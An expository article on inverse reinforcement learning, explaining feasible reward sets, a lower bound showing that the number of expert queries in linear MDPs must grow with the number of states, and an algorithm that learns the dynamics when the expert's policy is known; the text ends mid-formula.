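# Inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's policy is known

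## The notions needed to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it pursues. The agent is conventionally called "the expert", and the reward is a number attached to each choice in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines a task from demonstrations, to interpret what an agent is trying to achieve, and to carry a goal over to a new environment.

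How much a learner can infer depends on how well it knows the expert's policy, the full rule by which the expert chooses. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that a learner that has to learn the policy by sampling the expert's choices needs a number of samples that grows with the number of states, even in a favourable class of environments. They also proved that a learner that already knows the policy exactly still has to explore the environment, but the amount of exploration does not depend on the number of states. Even with exact knowledge of the policy, many rewards would account for it equally well, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility*.

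### States, actions, policies and Q-values

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose an operator looks after a factory machine for two shifts. In each shift, the machine is in one of two states, working or broken, and the operator takes one of two actions, running it or servicing it. Each shift is a step, and the number of steps is the horizon $H$, so here $H = 2$. One pass through all the steps is an episode.

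The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Suppose that running a working machine breaks it before the next shift with probability 0.6, that servicing it always keeps it working, and that a broken machine stays broken. The machine is working at the start of the first shift. The reward $r_h(s,a)$ is a number between −1 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Running a working machine has reward 1, servicing it has reward 0, and any shift with a broken machine has reward −1.

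A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Because the dynamics and the policy may both be random, we compare policies by their expected return, $J^{\pi}(r)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

To find one, it helps to work backwards with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. In the last shift nothing comes afterwards, so with a working machine running has a Q-value of 1 and servicing a Q-value of 0. In the first shift the future matters. If the operator acts as well as possible in the second shift, running now is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.8, and servicing now is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The optimal policy therefore services the machine first and runs it in the second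 shift, although running earns more on the day. In general, the Q-values under optimal play, written $Q^*$, satisfy

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

where $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ and the value after the last step is zero. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in every state that it reaches.

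### The inverse problem

Now suppose an observer knows how the machine works but not what the operator's reward is. The observer sees the operator always service the machine in the first shift and run it in the second, and wants to infer the reward from this behaviour.

Stuart Russell posed this kind of question in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down by hand. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Two of the three algorithms take the entire policy as given. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which the paper's abstract describes as the more realistic case.

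According to the survey, inferring the reward is useful even when the policy is known, because the reward can transfer to a changed environment. A slight change, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and a learner can compute a new policy from it.

The observer of the machine cannot tell which reward to transfer. The operator may value output and dislike breakdowns, as in the example, or may just enjoy servicing machines in the first shift. A reward of 1 for servicing in the first shift and 0 for everything else makes the same behaviour optimal. But given a machine that never breaks, an operator with the first reward would run it in both shifts, while one with the second would keep servicing it.

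This ambiguity is present in every such problem. If all rewards are zero, all policies have the same expected return, so the expert's policy is optimal and the zero reward is always a possible answer. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the same policies optimal. Halving every reward in the example, for instance, turns the comparison of 1 with 0.8 into one of 0.5 with 0.4. Adding the same amount to the reward for every choice raises the return of all policies equally, because all episodes have the same length. More data does not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's abstract with the observation that the reward is not identifiable even under perfect information about optimal behaviour.

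Researchers have dealt in several ways with the fact that more than one reward can fit the same policy. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other, worse policies. This gives a single reward, but one that depends partly on the heuristic. Others use more evidence, such as comparisons between options or demonstrations of the same goal in several environments. Cao and colleagues use such demonstrations from soft-optimal experts, whose choices are partly random. A more recent approach is to find all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one.

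Whichever approach is used, the inferred reward depends on a behavioural model, the assumed rule that turns an agent's reward into its policy. So far, the rule has been that the expert acts optimally. Lazzati and colleagues stress that the same policy leads to different rewards under different rules, such as one that allows the expert to fall short of the optimum by some known margin.

### The feasible set

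The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli and co-authors introduced it as an object of study in 2021, though Ng and Russell had already characterised the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Writing $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $J^*(r)$ for the best expected return that any policy achieves under $r$, the definition is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^{\pi^E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}.$$

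The simplest case has one state, one step and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The expert always takes $a_1$. With a single step, the Q-value of an action is just its reward, so the expert is optimal exactly when $r(a_1) \ge r(a_2)$. If each reward can range from −1 to 1, the possible pairs $(r(a_1), r(a_2))$ fill a square, and the feasible set is the half on one side of the diagonal $r(a_1) = r(a_2)$. Knowing the policy exactly rules out half of the candidates, and no further information about this policy could rule out more. If the expert instead chose randomly between the two actions, both would have to be optimal, and only the diagonal would remain.

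For longer problems there is an explicit formula. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a lemma by which a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{\pi^E_h(a \mid s) = 0\}$$

for some numbers $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1} = 0$, and some non-negative numbers $A_h(s,a)$. Here $V_h(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $h$, and $A_h(s,a)$ is the loss from taking an action that the expert never takes. The last factor is 1 for such actions and 0 for the rest. Anyone may pick the $V$s and $A$s freely, so long as the resulting rewards stay between −1 and 1, and each pick gives a reward that fits the expert. In the one-step case the formula gives $r(a_1) = V$ and $r(a_2) = V - A$, which is the same half-square.

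A learner has to know the dynamics, which enter the formula through the middle term, and the expert's policy, which enters only through which actions the expert never takes. The feasible set is therefore the same whether an optimal expert takes an action with probability 0.9 or 0.1.

Definitions in the literature differ on whether the expert must act optimally in states it never reaches. Metelli and colleagues require optimal action in every state at every step. Lazzati and colleagues use a definition based on expected return, which requires it only in the states the expert reaches. In the machine example, the operator's servicing keeps the machine from ever breaking, so nobody sees what the operator would do with a broken one. The definition based on expected return doesn't restrict what the operator would do in that case. It still constrains the reward for a broken machine, because the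 prospect of a breakdown affects whether servicing was worth it.

### What the learner may lack

In practice a learner may know neither the expert's policy nor the dynamics, and it needs a different kind of sample to learn about each. It learns about the policy from expert queries, each of which asks for the expert's action at a state the learner chooses, or from demonstrations, which are whole episodes of the expert acting. Queries give the learner more choice, because demonstrations show only the states the expert visits. It learns about the dynamics from exploration episodes, in which it acts in the environment without the expert and records the transitions.

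Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure how much data a method needs with two numbers, $\tau^E$ for samples from the expert and $\tau$ for exploration episodes. The distinction matters because a method can need few of one and impractically many of the other. Access to data also varies. A company may have a large archive of demonstrations and be free to explore in a simulator, or it may be unable to explore at all, as with a helicopter that a clumsy learner would damage.

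The policy is known if the expert's action probabilities are available as a function that can be evaluated at every relevant state, without estimation error and without using samples. The count $\tau^E$ then drops out, and only the dynamics remain to be learned. This condition is strong, and even a million demonstrations do not meet it if they miss any relevant state.

### Linear MDPs

With two states a learner can try everything. With a million states, or with a continuous range of them, it cannot, and it needs some structure that lets experience in one state inform it about others. The structure that Lazzati and colleagues assume is the linear MDP, an MDP whose dynamics and rewards are linear in $d$ known features of each state-action pair. A feature map $\phi$ assigns to each pair a list of $d$ numbers, and

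$$p_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean: multiply entry by entry and add up. The learner knows $\phi$. It does not know $\mu_h$, which fixes the dynamics, or $\theta_h$, which fixes the reward.

Suppose the machine's state is one of a million possible sensor readings, with $\phi(s,\text{run}) = (1,0)$ and $\phi(s,\text{service}) = (0,1)$ for every reading $s$. The next reading then comes from one distribution after running and from another after servicing, and the reward at each step consists of two numbers, one per action. Here $d = 2$, however many readings there are. A richer map might give some pair the features (0.7, 0.3), so that the next reading comes from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. The assumption would then require the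 reward for that pair to be the same weighted average of the two numbers. Lazzati and colleagues call the assumption too strong to hold consistently in real applications and treat it as a first step towards more general models.

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states also counts as linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. But $d$ then equals the number of states times the number of actions, so a complexity that depends on $d$ instead of the number of states is an improvement only when a much smaller set of features can represent the MDP.

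Linearity also shrinks the feasible set, sometimes drastically. Lazzati and colleagues give a pair of examples with two states, two actions, one step and an expert who takes $a_1$ in both states. In the first example, the single feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, so the reward is $\theta$ for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, and the expert is optimal for every $\theta \ge 0$. The second example swaps the feature's values in the second state. The expert is then optimal in the first state only if $\theta \ge 0$ and in the second only if $\theta \le 0$, which leaves only the zero reward. This answer is unique but uninformative, because either the expert was indifferent between the actions or the features described its preferences poorly.

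The linear MDP assumption constrains the dynamics and the reward, but the expert's policy can still differ from one state to the next, so the assumption alone does not keep the number of expert queries small.

### What counts as a good estimate

A learner that works from samples cannot guarantee the exact feasible set. Its samples may be unrepresentative, and even typical samples will give a slightly inaccurate estimate of the dynamics. The usual requirement allows for both problems. The user chooses an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the learner must return an estimate within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95 per cent of runs must end with an error of no more than 0.1. A method that meets this requirement is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Lazzati and colleagues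 call it efficient if neither of its two sample counts depends on the number of states, though it may still need a great many samples.

Since the estimate is a set of rewards, "within $\epsilon$" needs a distance between sets. The choice in this literature is the Hausdorff distance. Given a distance $d(r,\hat r)$ between single rewards, the distance between the true set $\mathcal{R}$ and the estimate $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is

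$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\Big\{ \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \inf_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r) \Big\}.$$

This distance is the larger of two numbers. The first is the greatest distance from any true reward to its nearest estimated reward, and the second is the greatest distance from any estimated reward to its nearest true reward. If the larger number is small, every true reward is close to an estimated one and every estimated reward is close to a true one.

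Both directions are necessary. With one state and two actions, a learner might return a set that contains only the zero reward. That reward is feasible, so the set contains no infeasible rewards. But the reward with $r(a_1) = 1$ and $r(a_2) = -1$ is also feasible. If the distance between two rewards is their largest difference on any action, this reward is at distance 1 from the zero reward. The Hausdorff distance is 1, so the learner fails for any $\epsilon < 1$.

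The distance between two individual rewards can be defined in different ways. Metelli and colleagues take the largest difference over all states, actions and steps. Lazzati and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, sum the expected differences along an episode, using the policy that makes this sum largest, and apply a scaling factor. An error in the reward for a broken machine in the first shift adds nothing to this second distance, because the machine starts in working order and no policy can reach that situation. This is reasonable when there are very many states, since a learner cannot explore the unreachable ones.

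A small error in what the learner knows should also lead to only a small error in the set it returns, and Metelli and colleagues proved such a bound for finite state spaces. They define a number $\rho$ that combines errors about the dynamics with errors about which actions the expert takes, and show that the Hausdorff distance between the returned set and the true feasible set is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. The guarantee relies on the reward being free to vary with state, action and step. When rewards can depend only on the state, an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can shift the feasible set by at least 1, as they show with an example in which the error moves a probability from just above one half to just below it.

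In $\rho$, the error about the dynamics can be made as small as the learner likes by collecting more data, but the error about the policy is all or nothing, because the expert either takes an action or never does. If a learner believes that the expert in the one-state example takes $a_2$ when it actually takes $a_1$, then $\rho = 1$, the bound is 1, and the true distance between the two half-squares is also 1.

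## Why samples of an expert's behaviour are not enough in large state spaces

When the expert is optimal, the only part of its policy that affects the feasible set is which actions it never takes. A mistake about a single action can move the set by as much as 1, so a learner has to identify these actions exactly. How hard that is depends on the kind of access the learner has to the policy and on the number of states.

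### Four kinds of access to a policy

Suppose the machine's state is one of a million possible sensor readings, and the operator follows some rule for when to service it. If the learner has recorded demonstrations, common readings appear in them thousands of times and rare ones perhaps never.

Expert queries let the learner choose the reading and the step to ask about. Theoretical papers call the source of the answers a generative model. If the operator is deterministic, always taking the same action at a given reading and step, one answer is enough to learn what the operator does there. If the operator acts partly at random, the answer shows one action that the operator sometimes takes, and there may be others.

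The learner may instead know the policy's support, which is the set of actions that have positive probability for each reading and step. The support does not show whether the operator takes an action nine times in ten or once in a thousand. This makes no difference if the expert is optimal, but a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities carry information about the reward.

Finally, the learner may know the policy as a function, such as "service the machine at any reading above 700,000 and otherwise run it". This rule gives an action for each of the million readings, including those that have never occurred.

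A learner with exact answers to some queries does not yet know the policy. Suppose there are a million possible readings, and a deterministic operator has answered truthfully at all but one. The learner still does not know what the operator does at the last reading, and nothing in the definition of an MDP lets it infer that action from the others. The same is true if the learner has a sealed program that computes the operator's action at any reading and counts every call. Until the learner has run the program at every reading, it knows only the actions at the readings it has tried.

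In their preprint *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove their negative result for a learner that can make queries. They regard this as the easiest way to learn from samples of an expert, and note that most real applications offer only a fixed set of demonstrations.

### What the policy costs when there are few states

With few states, a learner can query the expert about all of them. If the expert is deterministic, this takes one query per state and step, or $HS$ queries for $S$ states and $H$ steps, which is four for the machine with two states and two shifts. If the expert's policy is the same at every step, $S$ queries are enough.

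An expert who acts partly at random requires more, because the learner has to see every action in the support at least once. Metelli and colleagues assume that there is a known number $\pi_{\min}$ such that the expert takes each action either never or with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. The chance that $n$ queries at one state all miss a given action in the support is then at most $(1-\pi_{\min})^n$, and this falls below $\delta$ once

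$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}.$$

When $\pi_{\min}$ is small, the denominator is close to $\pi_{\min}$, so the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$. A learner needs 59 queries at a state to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that the expert takes there 5 per cent of the time, and 299 queries if the expert takes the action 1 per cent of the time.

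No cleverer method avoids this cost. Metelli and colleagues compare an expert who always takes the action $a_0$ with one who does the same everywhere except in one state at one step, where it takes another action $a_*$ with probability $\pi_{\min}$. The first expert is optimal for a reward of 1 for $a_0$ and −1 for $a_*$ in that state. The second has to be indifferent between the two actions, so their rewards must be equal, and the closest equal pair is 0 and 0. The two feasible sets are therefore at distance 1 or more, and the learner has to catch the rare action wherever it might be. Metelli and colleagues derive from this that, for some experts, any learner needs on average at least

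$$\frac{SH}{8\,\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

queries, even if it already knows the dynamics. The bound goes to infinity as $\pi_{\min}$ goes to zero, so without some such minimum the problem is not learnable at all.

Learning from demonstrations also depends on $d_{\min}$, the smallest probability with which the expert occupies any state-action pair it can reach at a given step. According to Lazzati and colleagues, earlier work shows that a number of episodes proportional to $1/d_{\min}$ is enough to learn the support exactly with high probability. The probabilities of all the pairs at one step add up to 1, so if the expert can reach $S$ states at some step, $d_{\min}$ is at most $1/S$, and $1/d_{\min}$ is at least $S$. If a pair occurs in one episode out of 10,000 on average, it takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

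All of this is cheap beside the cost of learning the dynamics. Metelli and colleagues prove that when the dynamics may differ from step to step, a learner in the worst case needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and each sample is one observed transition from a state, action and step that the learner chooses. They also show that a simple method, which samples every combination equally often, needs no more than this apart from logarithmic factors.

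For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.03, the theorem's constants give a lower bound of about 6.8 million samples for learning the dynamics. Learning a deterministic expert's policy takes 2,000 queries, one for each state and step. If the expert acts at random with $\pi_{\min} = 0.05$, 244 queries at each state and step are enough to find every action in the support with the required probability, for a total of 488,000.

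Learning the dynamics takes more samples than learning the policy's support for two reasons. First, the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities to within some error $\epsilon$, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. The support is just the set of actions the expert ever takes in each state, so the number of samples needed to find it doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. Second, the dynamics specify a distribution over $S$ next states for each of the $S$ states, so the number of samples needed to learn them can grow with $S^2$, while the number needed for the policy grows roughly in proportion to $S$. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known policy in the main part of their paper and leave the unknown policy to an appendix.

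In large state spaces, the expert's policy becomes harder to estimate than the dynamics. A linear MDP lets a learner estimate the dynamics without visiting every state, but it doesn't do the same for the policy.

### The lower bound and its proof

Lazzati and colleagues state that, in a linear MDP with $S$ states and a deterministic expert, any PAC algorithm for the feasible set needs $\tau^E = \Omega(S)$ expert queries. This means that in the worst case the number of queries grows at least in proportion to $S$.

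The proof needs only a simple environment with $S$ states and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each episode starts in a uniformly random state and ends after one action, so there are no transitions to learn. The single feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in every state, so $a_1$ always gives the same reward $\theta$ and $a_2$ always gives 0.

Now compare two experts. The constant expert takes $a_1$ in every state. The odd expert takes $a_2$ in one state, $\bar s$, and $a_1$ in all others.

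The constant expert's feasible set is $\theta \ge 0$. For the odd expert, $\bar s$ adds the constraint $\theta \le 0$, which leaves only the zero reward, as in the two-state example with the swapped feature.

These sets are far apart. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, the constant expert's set contains the reward $\theta = 1$, which is at distance 1 from the zero reward. In the 2024 proof, $\theta$ can be any size and the distance is scaled, so a positive $\theta$ is at distance $\theta/\max\{1,\theta\}$ from zero, whose largest value is also 1.

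If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is below one half, no estimate can be within $\epsilon$ of both sets, because the sets would then have to be within $2\epsilon$ of each other, and they are farther apart than that. The learner therefore has to determine which of the two experts it is observing, and the experts behave identically except in $\bar s$.

It remains to count the queries. Suppose the learner makes at most $n$ queries when it faces the constant expert. It may choose its states at random, so each state has some probability of coming up. These $S$ probabilities add up to at most $n$, so at least one state comes up with probability no greater than $n/S$. Let $\bar s$ be that state. As long as the learner does not query $\bar s$, it receives the same answers from the odd expert as from the constant one and behaves in the same way. The probability that it returns a set close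 to $\{0\}$ can therefore differ between the two experts by at most $n/S$. But this probability must be at least $1-\delta$ for the odd expert and at most $\delta$ for the constant one. Hence $n/S \ge 1 - 2\delta$, or

$$n \ge (1-2\delta)\,S.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner has to query at least 90 per cent of the states. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues use one constant expert and $S$ others, one for each state, which differ from it only in that state. They state the bound as at least $S$ queries for an algorithm that must work for every accuracy and every failure probability.

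With a million states, finding the odd one can take an impractical number of queries, even though each query is trivial. All states have the same features, so the learner has no reason to query one before another. If there is an odd state, querying 100,000 different states at random gives only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance requires 950,000. If the learner has demonstrations instead of queries, each one shows the expert in a random state, and states repeat. The chance of missing the odd state after $n$ demonstrations is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which falls to 5 per cent only after about three million.

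A learner that has the policy as a function can tell whether there is an odd state without taking any samples, so in this environment it would know the exact feasible set. In longer problems, it would only have to learn the dynamics.

### Why linear dynamics do not help

The result may seem surprising, because linear MDPs are among the standard settings in which ordinary reinforcement learning copes with very many states. It copes because the Q-values of every policy are linear in the features. At each step there is a list of $d$ weights $w_h$ such that

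$$Q_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w_h\rangle$$

for all states and actions. A learner that has estimated the $d$ weights for optimal play can compute a good action in any state, including states it has never visited.

A few observations of an optimal expert may not determine its policy, because several actions can tie for the highest Q-value. The Q-values depend on $d$ weights, and if the best action were always unique, a few observations would determine the weights and with them the policy. In the environment of the proof, a positive $\theta$ makes $a_1$ the only optimal action in every state, and a negative $\theta$ does the same for $a_2$. When $\theta = 0$, the two actions are equally good everywhere, so all $2^S$ deterministic policies are optimal. Knowing the weights is then not enough to tell which of the tied actions the expert takes in each state.

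When several actions are tied for best, an agent collecting reward can take any of them, but in inverse reinforcement learning the expert's choice among them changes the inferred reward. Each observed action adds a constraint on the same $d$ weights, and a constraint from one state out of a million counts as much as the constraints from all the others.

### Smooth features and smooth experts

In many environments, states have a natural distance between them, and we would expect nearby states to be alike. Lazzati and colleagues ask whether assumptions of this kind reduce the number of queries. They consider two such assumptions, which look similar but have opposite effects.

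The first assumption is that the features of each action change smoothly with the state:

$$\|\phi(s,a) - \phi(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for all actions $a$ and some constant $L$. Since Q-values are linear in the features, nearby states then have similar Q-values, so a learner could cover the state space with a grid and use the values at the nearest grid point. This is useful for planning but does nothing for the lower bound. In the environment of the proof, the features are the same in all states, so the left-hand side is always zero and the assumption holds as comfortably as it possibly could. The odd state is still there. Smooth features limit how much the consequences of an action can vary between neighbouring states, but the expert can still choose a different action in each.

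The second assumption concerns the features of the action that the expert actually takes:

$$\|\phi(s,\pi^E_h(s)) - \phi(s',\pi^E_h(s'))\| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

In other words, if two states are close together, the expert's actions in them have nearly the same effect. The feature of the odd expert's chosen action drops from 1 to 0 at $\bar s$, which breaks this rule unless every other state is at least $1/L$ away from $\bar s$.

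With this assumption, one query can reveal the expert's action in all nearby states. Let $\Delta$ be a number smaller than the smallest non-zero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. If the learner has queried a state $s'$, then in any state $s$ within $\Delta/(2L)$ of $s'$, the feature of the expert's action is within $\Delta/2$ of the feature observed in $s'$. Two actions in $s$ with different features cannot both be this close, because their features would then be at most $\Delta$ apart. So the learner can identify the expert's action in $s$ without a query, except that it cannot distinguish actions with identical features, which have the same effects. The number of queries at each step is the number of balls of radius $\Delta/(2L)$ needed to cover the state space.

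For example, let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $L = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.5$. The radius is 0.05, so ten queries at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95 cover all of the infinitely many states at a given step. Suppose the expert's action at 0.35 has feature 0.8. At 0.38, the feature of the expert's action can differ from 0.8 by at most 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, so it lies between 0.65 and 0.95. If the two available actions at 0.38 have features 0.75 and 0.15, the expert must take the one with 0.75.

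Ten queries are enough because the state is a single number. If the state were six numbers, and the distance between two states were the largest difference in any one of them, the same radius would require $10^6$ queries. Lazzati and colleagues also point out that in an infinite state space the gap between the features of different actions may shrink to zero, in which case the method fails.

The assumption is also more restrictive than it looks, because even a simple threshold policy can violate it. Suppose that running the machine has the features (1, 0) and servicing it has the features (0, 1) at every reading, and that the operator services it whenever the reading exceeds 0.7. The features of the chosen action then jump at 0.7, and no finite $L$ allows a jump between readings that are arbitrarily close together. Lazzati and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result for a different reason.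 The assumption helps only by letting the learner reconstruct the expert's policy exactly, so it avoids the problem of learning from an imperfectly known policy instead of solving it.

### How much the bound depends on ties

A natural objection is that the odd expert is unusual. It is optimal only for the zero reward, so it has no preferences, yet it takes the same action in all states but one. If we ruled out the zero reward in the environment of the proof, a single query would be enough. An answer of $a_1$ would mean that $\theta$ is positive, and an answer of $a_2$ would mean that it is negative.

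Ruling out the zero reward does not help in general. If we add one more state, in which both experts take $a_1$, and give $a_1$ a separate feature there, a reward consists of two numbers: $\theta_1$ for taking $a_1$ in the new state and $\theta_2$ for taking it anywhere else. The constant expert is optimal whenever both numbers are non-negative. The odd expert is optimal whenever $\theta_1 \ge 0$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, which includes nonzero rewards such as $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$. The learner still has to search nearly all of the original states to find out whether $\theta_2$ can be positive. The construction depends on the expert being indifferent in most states and breaking almost all of its ties in the same way.

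One could also exclude ties by requiring the expert's action to beat every other action by a minimum margin. But Metelli and colleagues show that, with a long enough horizon, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated dynamics can mean that no reward satisfies the margin, even though some reward satisfies it under the true dynamics. The learner would need fewer answers from the expert but could no longer rely on an approximate model of the environment.

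The more serious part of the objection is that the odd expert's deviation can have almost no effect on its return. Suppose $\theta = 1$. The best possible expected return is then 1, and the odd expert, who gives up the reward in one state out of $S$, gets $1 - 1/S$. With a million states it loses one millionth. For practical purposes, $\theta = 1$ explains its behaviour almost perfectly, but the feasible set excludes this reward along with $\theta = -1$, under which the odd expert would do nearly as badly as possible. A good part of the difficulty therefore comes from the definition of the feasible set, which shrinks from a half-line to a point after a negligible change in behaviour.

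Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set "unstable" because changing the expert's action in a single state can shrink it from a continuum of rewards to one, or expand it from one to a continuum. They conclude that recovering the set exactly requires knowing the expert's exact policy almost everywhere. To avoid this requirement, they grade each reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it, a measure they call reward compatibility.

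### Suboptimal experts and other classes of environment

The instability also affects how much we can rely on extensions of the theorem. In the 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts who are not quite optimal. The learner knows a range for how far the expert's expected return falls short of the best possible, and the feasible set contains all rewards that put the shortfall in this range. They use the same environment and experts as before and again find that the learner needs at least $S$ queries.

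The reason is much weaker in this case. Here the shortfall can be anything from zero to $U = 0.01$. The constant expert loses nothing if $\theta$ is positive and $-\theta$ if $\theta$ is negative, so its feasible set runs from −0.01 to 1. The odd expert loses $\theta/S$ if $\theta$ is positive. With a million states this is at most one millionth, so all positive values up to 1 are now feasible for it too. If $\theta$ is negative, it loses $-\theta(S-1)/S$, slightly less than the constant expert, so its feasible set runs from about −0.01000001 to 1. The two sets still differ, but only by about 0.00000001.

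The theorem holds because success is defined as reaching every accuracy, however fine, and at a fine enough accuracy the learner has to tell even these two sets apart. At an accuracy of 0.1, the learner could return either set for both experts. So for experts with a small permitted shortfall, this construction does not show that approximate learning requires many samples, and the half-line no longer collapses when the expert deviates in one state. The original theorem is stronger because its two sets stay a distance of 1 apart however many states there are.

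The extension to linear mixture MDPs is more robust. In these environments the dynamics are an unknown weighted combination of known transition models, and the reward can take any value for any state and action. Lazzati and colleagues sketch the argument. A learner that has not seen the expert's action in some state does not know which action should have the higher reward there, and observing the expert in other states does not help because rewards in different states are unrelated.

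Take the one-step environment again, with unrestricted rewards between −1 and 1, and suppose the learner has queried half of the states. Two experts could give the same answers in those states and take opposite actions in all the others. Consider a reward that, in every unqueried state, is 1 for the first expert's action and −1 for the alternative. In each of those states, it is at a distance of at least 1 from any reward for which the second expert is optimal, so the distance averaged over all states is at least one half. The learner has received the same answers from both experts, so whatever set of rewards it returns is wrong by at least a quarter for one of them. An accuracy finer than a quarter therefore requires answers from more than half of the states. This difficulty does not depend on ties, since each expert is optimal for many rewards that strictly favour its own actions, or on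 one exceptional state, since the distance gives each state a weight of only $1/S$.

The original theorem also applies to every class of environments that includes the linear MDPs, such as problems with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension. Researchers have found efficient algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning under both of these broader conditions. A learner that must succeed throughout such a class must also succeed in the linear MDPs, so it needs at least as many queries in the worst case. Lazzati and colleagues infer that, when the goal is the feasible set, efficient inverse reinforcement learning requires stronger assumptions than efficient reinforcement learning does.

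## How a known policy removes the dependence on the number of states

A learner that knows the expert's policy only has to learn the dynamics, and in a linear MDP, Algorithm 1 in the 2024 paper by Lazzati and colleagues does this without visiting every state. They prove that its output is within $\epsilon$ of the true feasible set with probability at least $1-\delta$ after at most

$$\tau \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right)$$

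exploration episodes, provided that the learner also knows which states the expert visits at each step. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constant factors and logarithms. The number of states does not appear, so the bound is the same for a thousand sensor readings as for a continuous range of them.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the expert's policy and the set of all state-step pairs that the expert visits. As always in a linear MDP, the learner also knows the feature map $\phi$.

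In the first line, the learner explores by running $\tau$ episodes without the expert or any reward, and it records every transition. The algorithm does not specify the exploration method.

The next lines fit a model of the dynamics to these records by regularised least squares, which is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. For each step $h$, the learner computes the $d \times d$ matrix

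$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} x_k x_k^{\top},$$

where $x_k$ lists the features of the state and action that the learner recorded at step $h$ of episode $k$, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty. The matrix summarises how much data the learner has about each direction in feature space. If running the machine has features (1, 0) and servicing it has features (0, 1), the two numbers on the diagonal of $\Lambda_h$ are one plus the number of times the learner ran the machine at step $h$ and one plus the number of times it serviced it. The other entries are zero.

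The fitted dynamics are then a weighted collection of the next states that occurred during exploration:

$$\hat p_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} x_k\, \mathbb{1}_{s'_k}(\cdot),$$

where $s'_k$ is the state that came next in episode $k$, and $\mathbb{1}_{s'_k}$ puts a weight of one on that state and zero on all others. Suppose the learner has run the machine 9,999 times in the first shift and there are a million possible readings. Each reading that followed a run gets a weight of 1/10,000 for every time it occurred. At least 990,001 readings get a weight of zero, so the model is a very poor guide to the probability of any single reading.

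Planning needs only averages of the next state's value, not those probabilities. If each reading has a value between −1 and 1, the average over the 9,999 recorded readings has a standard error of at most about 0.01, whether there are a thousand possible readings or a billion.

The weights need not form a probability distribution. In this example they add up to 0.9999 because of the penalty, and some weights can be negative when the features of different actions overlap. The learner can still compute Q-values by working backwards from the last step, using the fitted averages in place of the true ones.

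The last line defines the output. The learner keeps every reward $\hat r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^E_h(\cdot \mid s)}\, Q^*_h(s,a';\hat p,\hat r) \;\ge\; Q^*_h(s,a;\hat p,\hat r)$$

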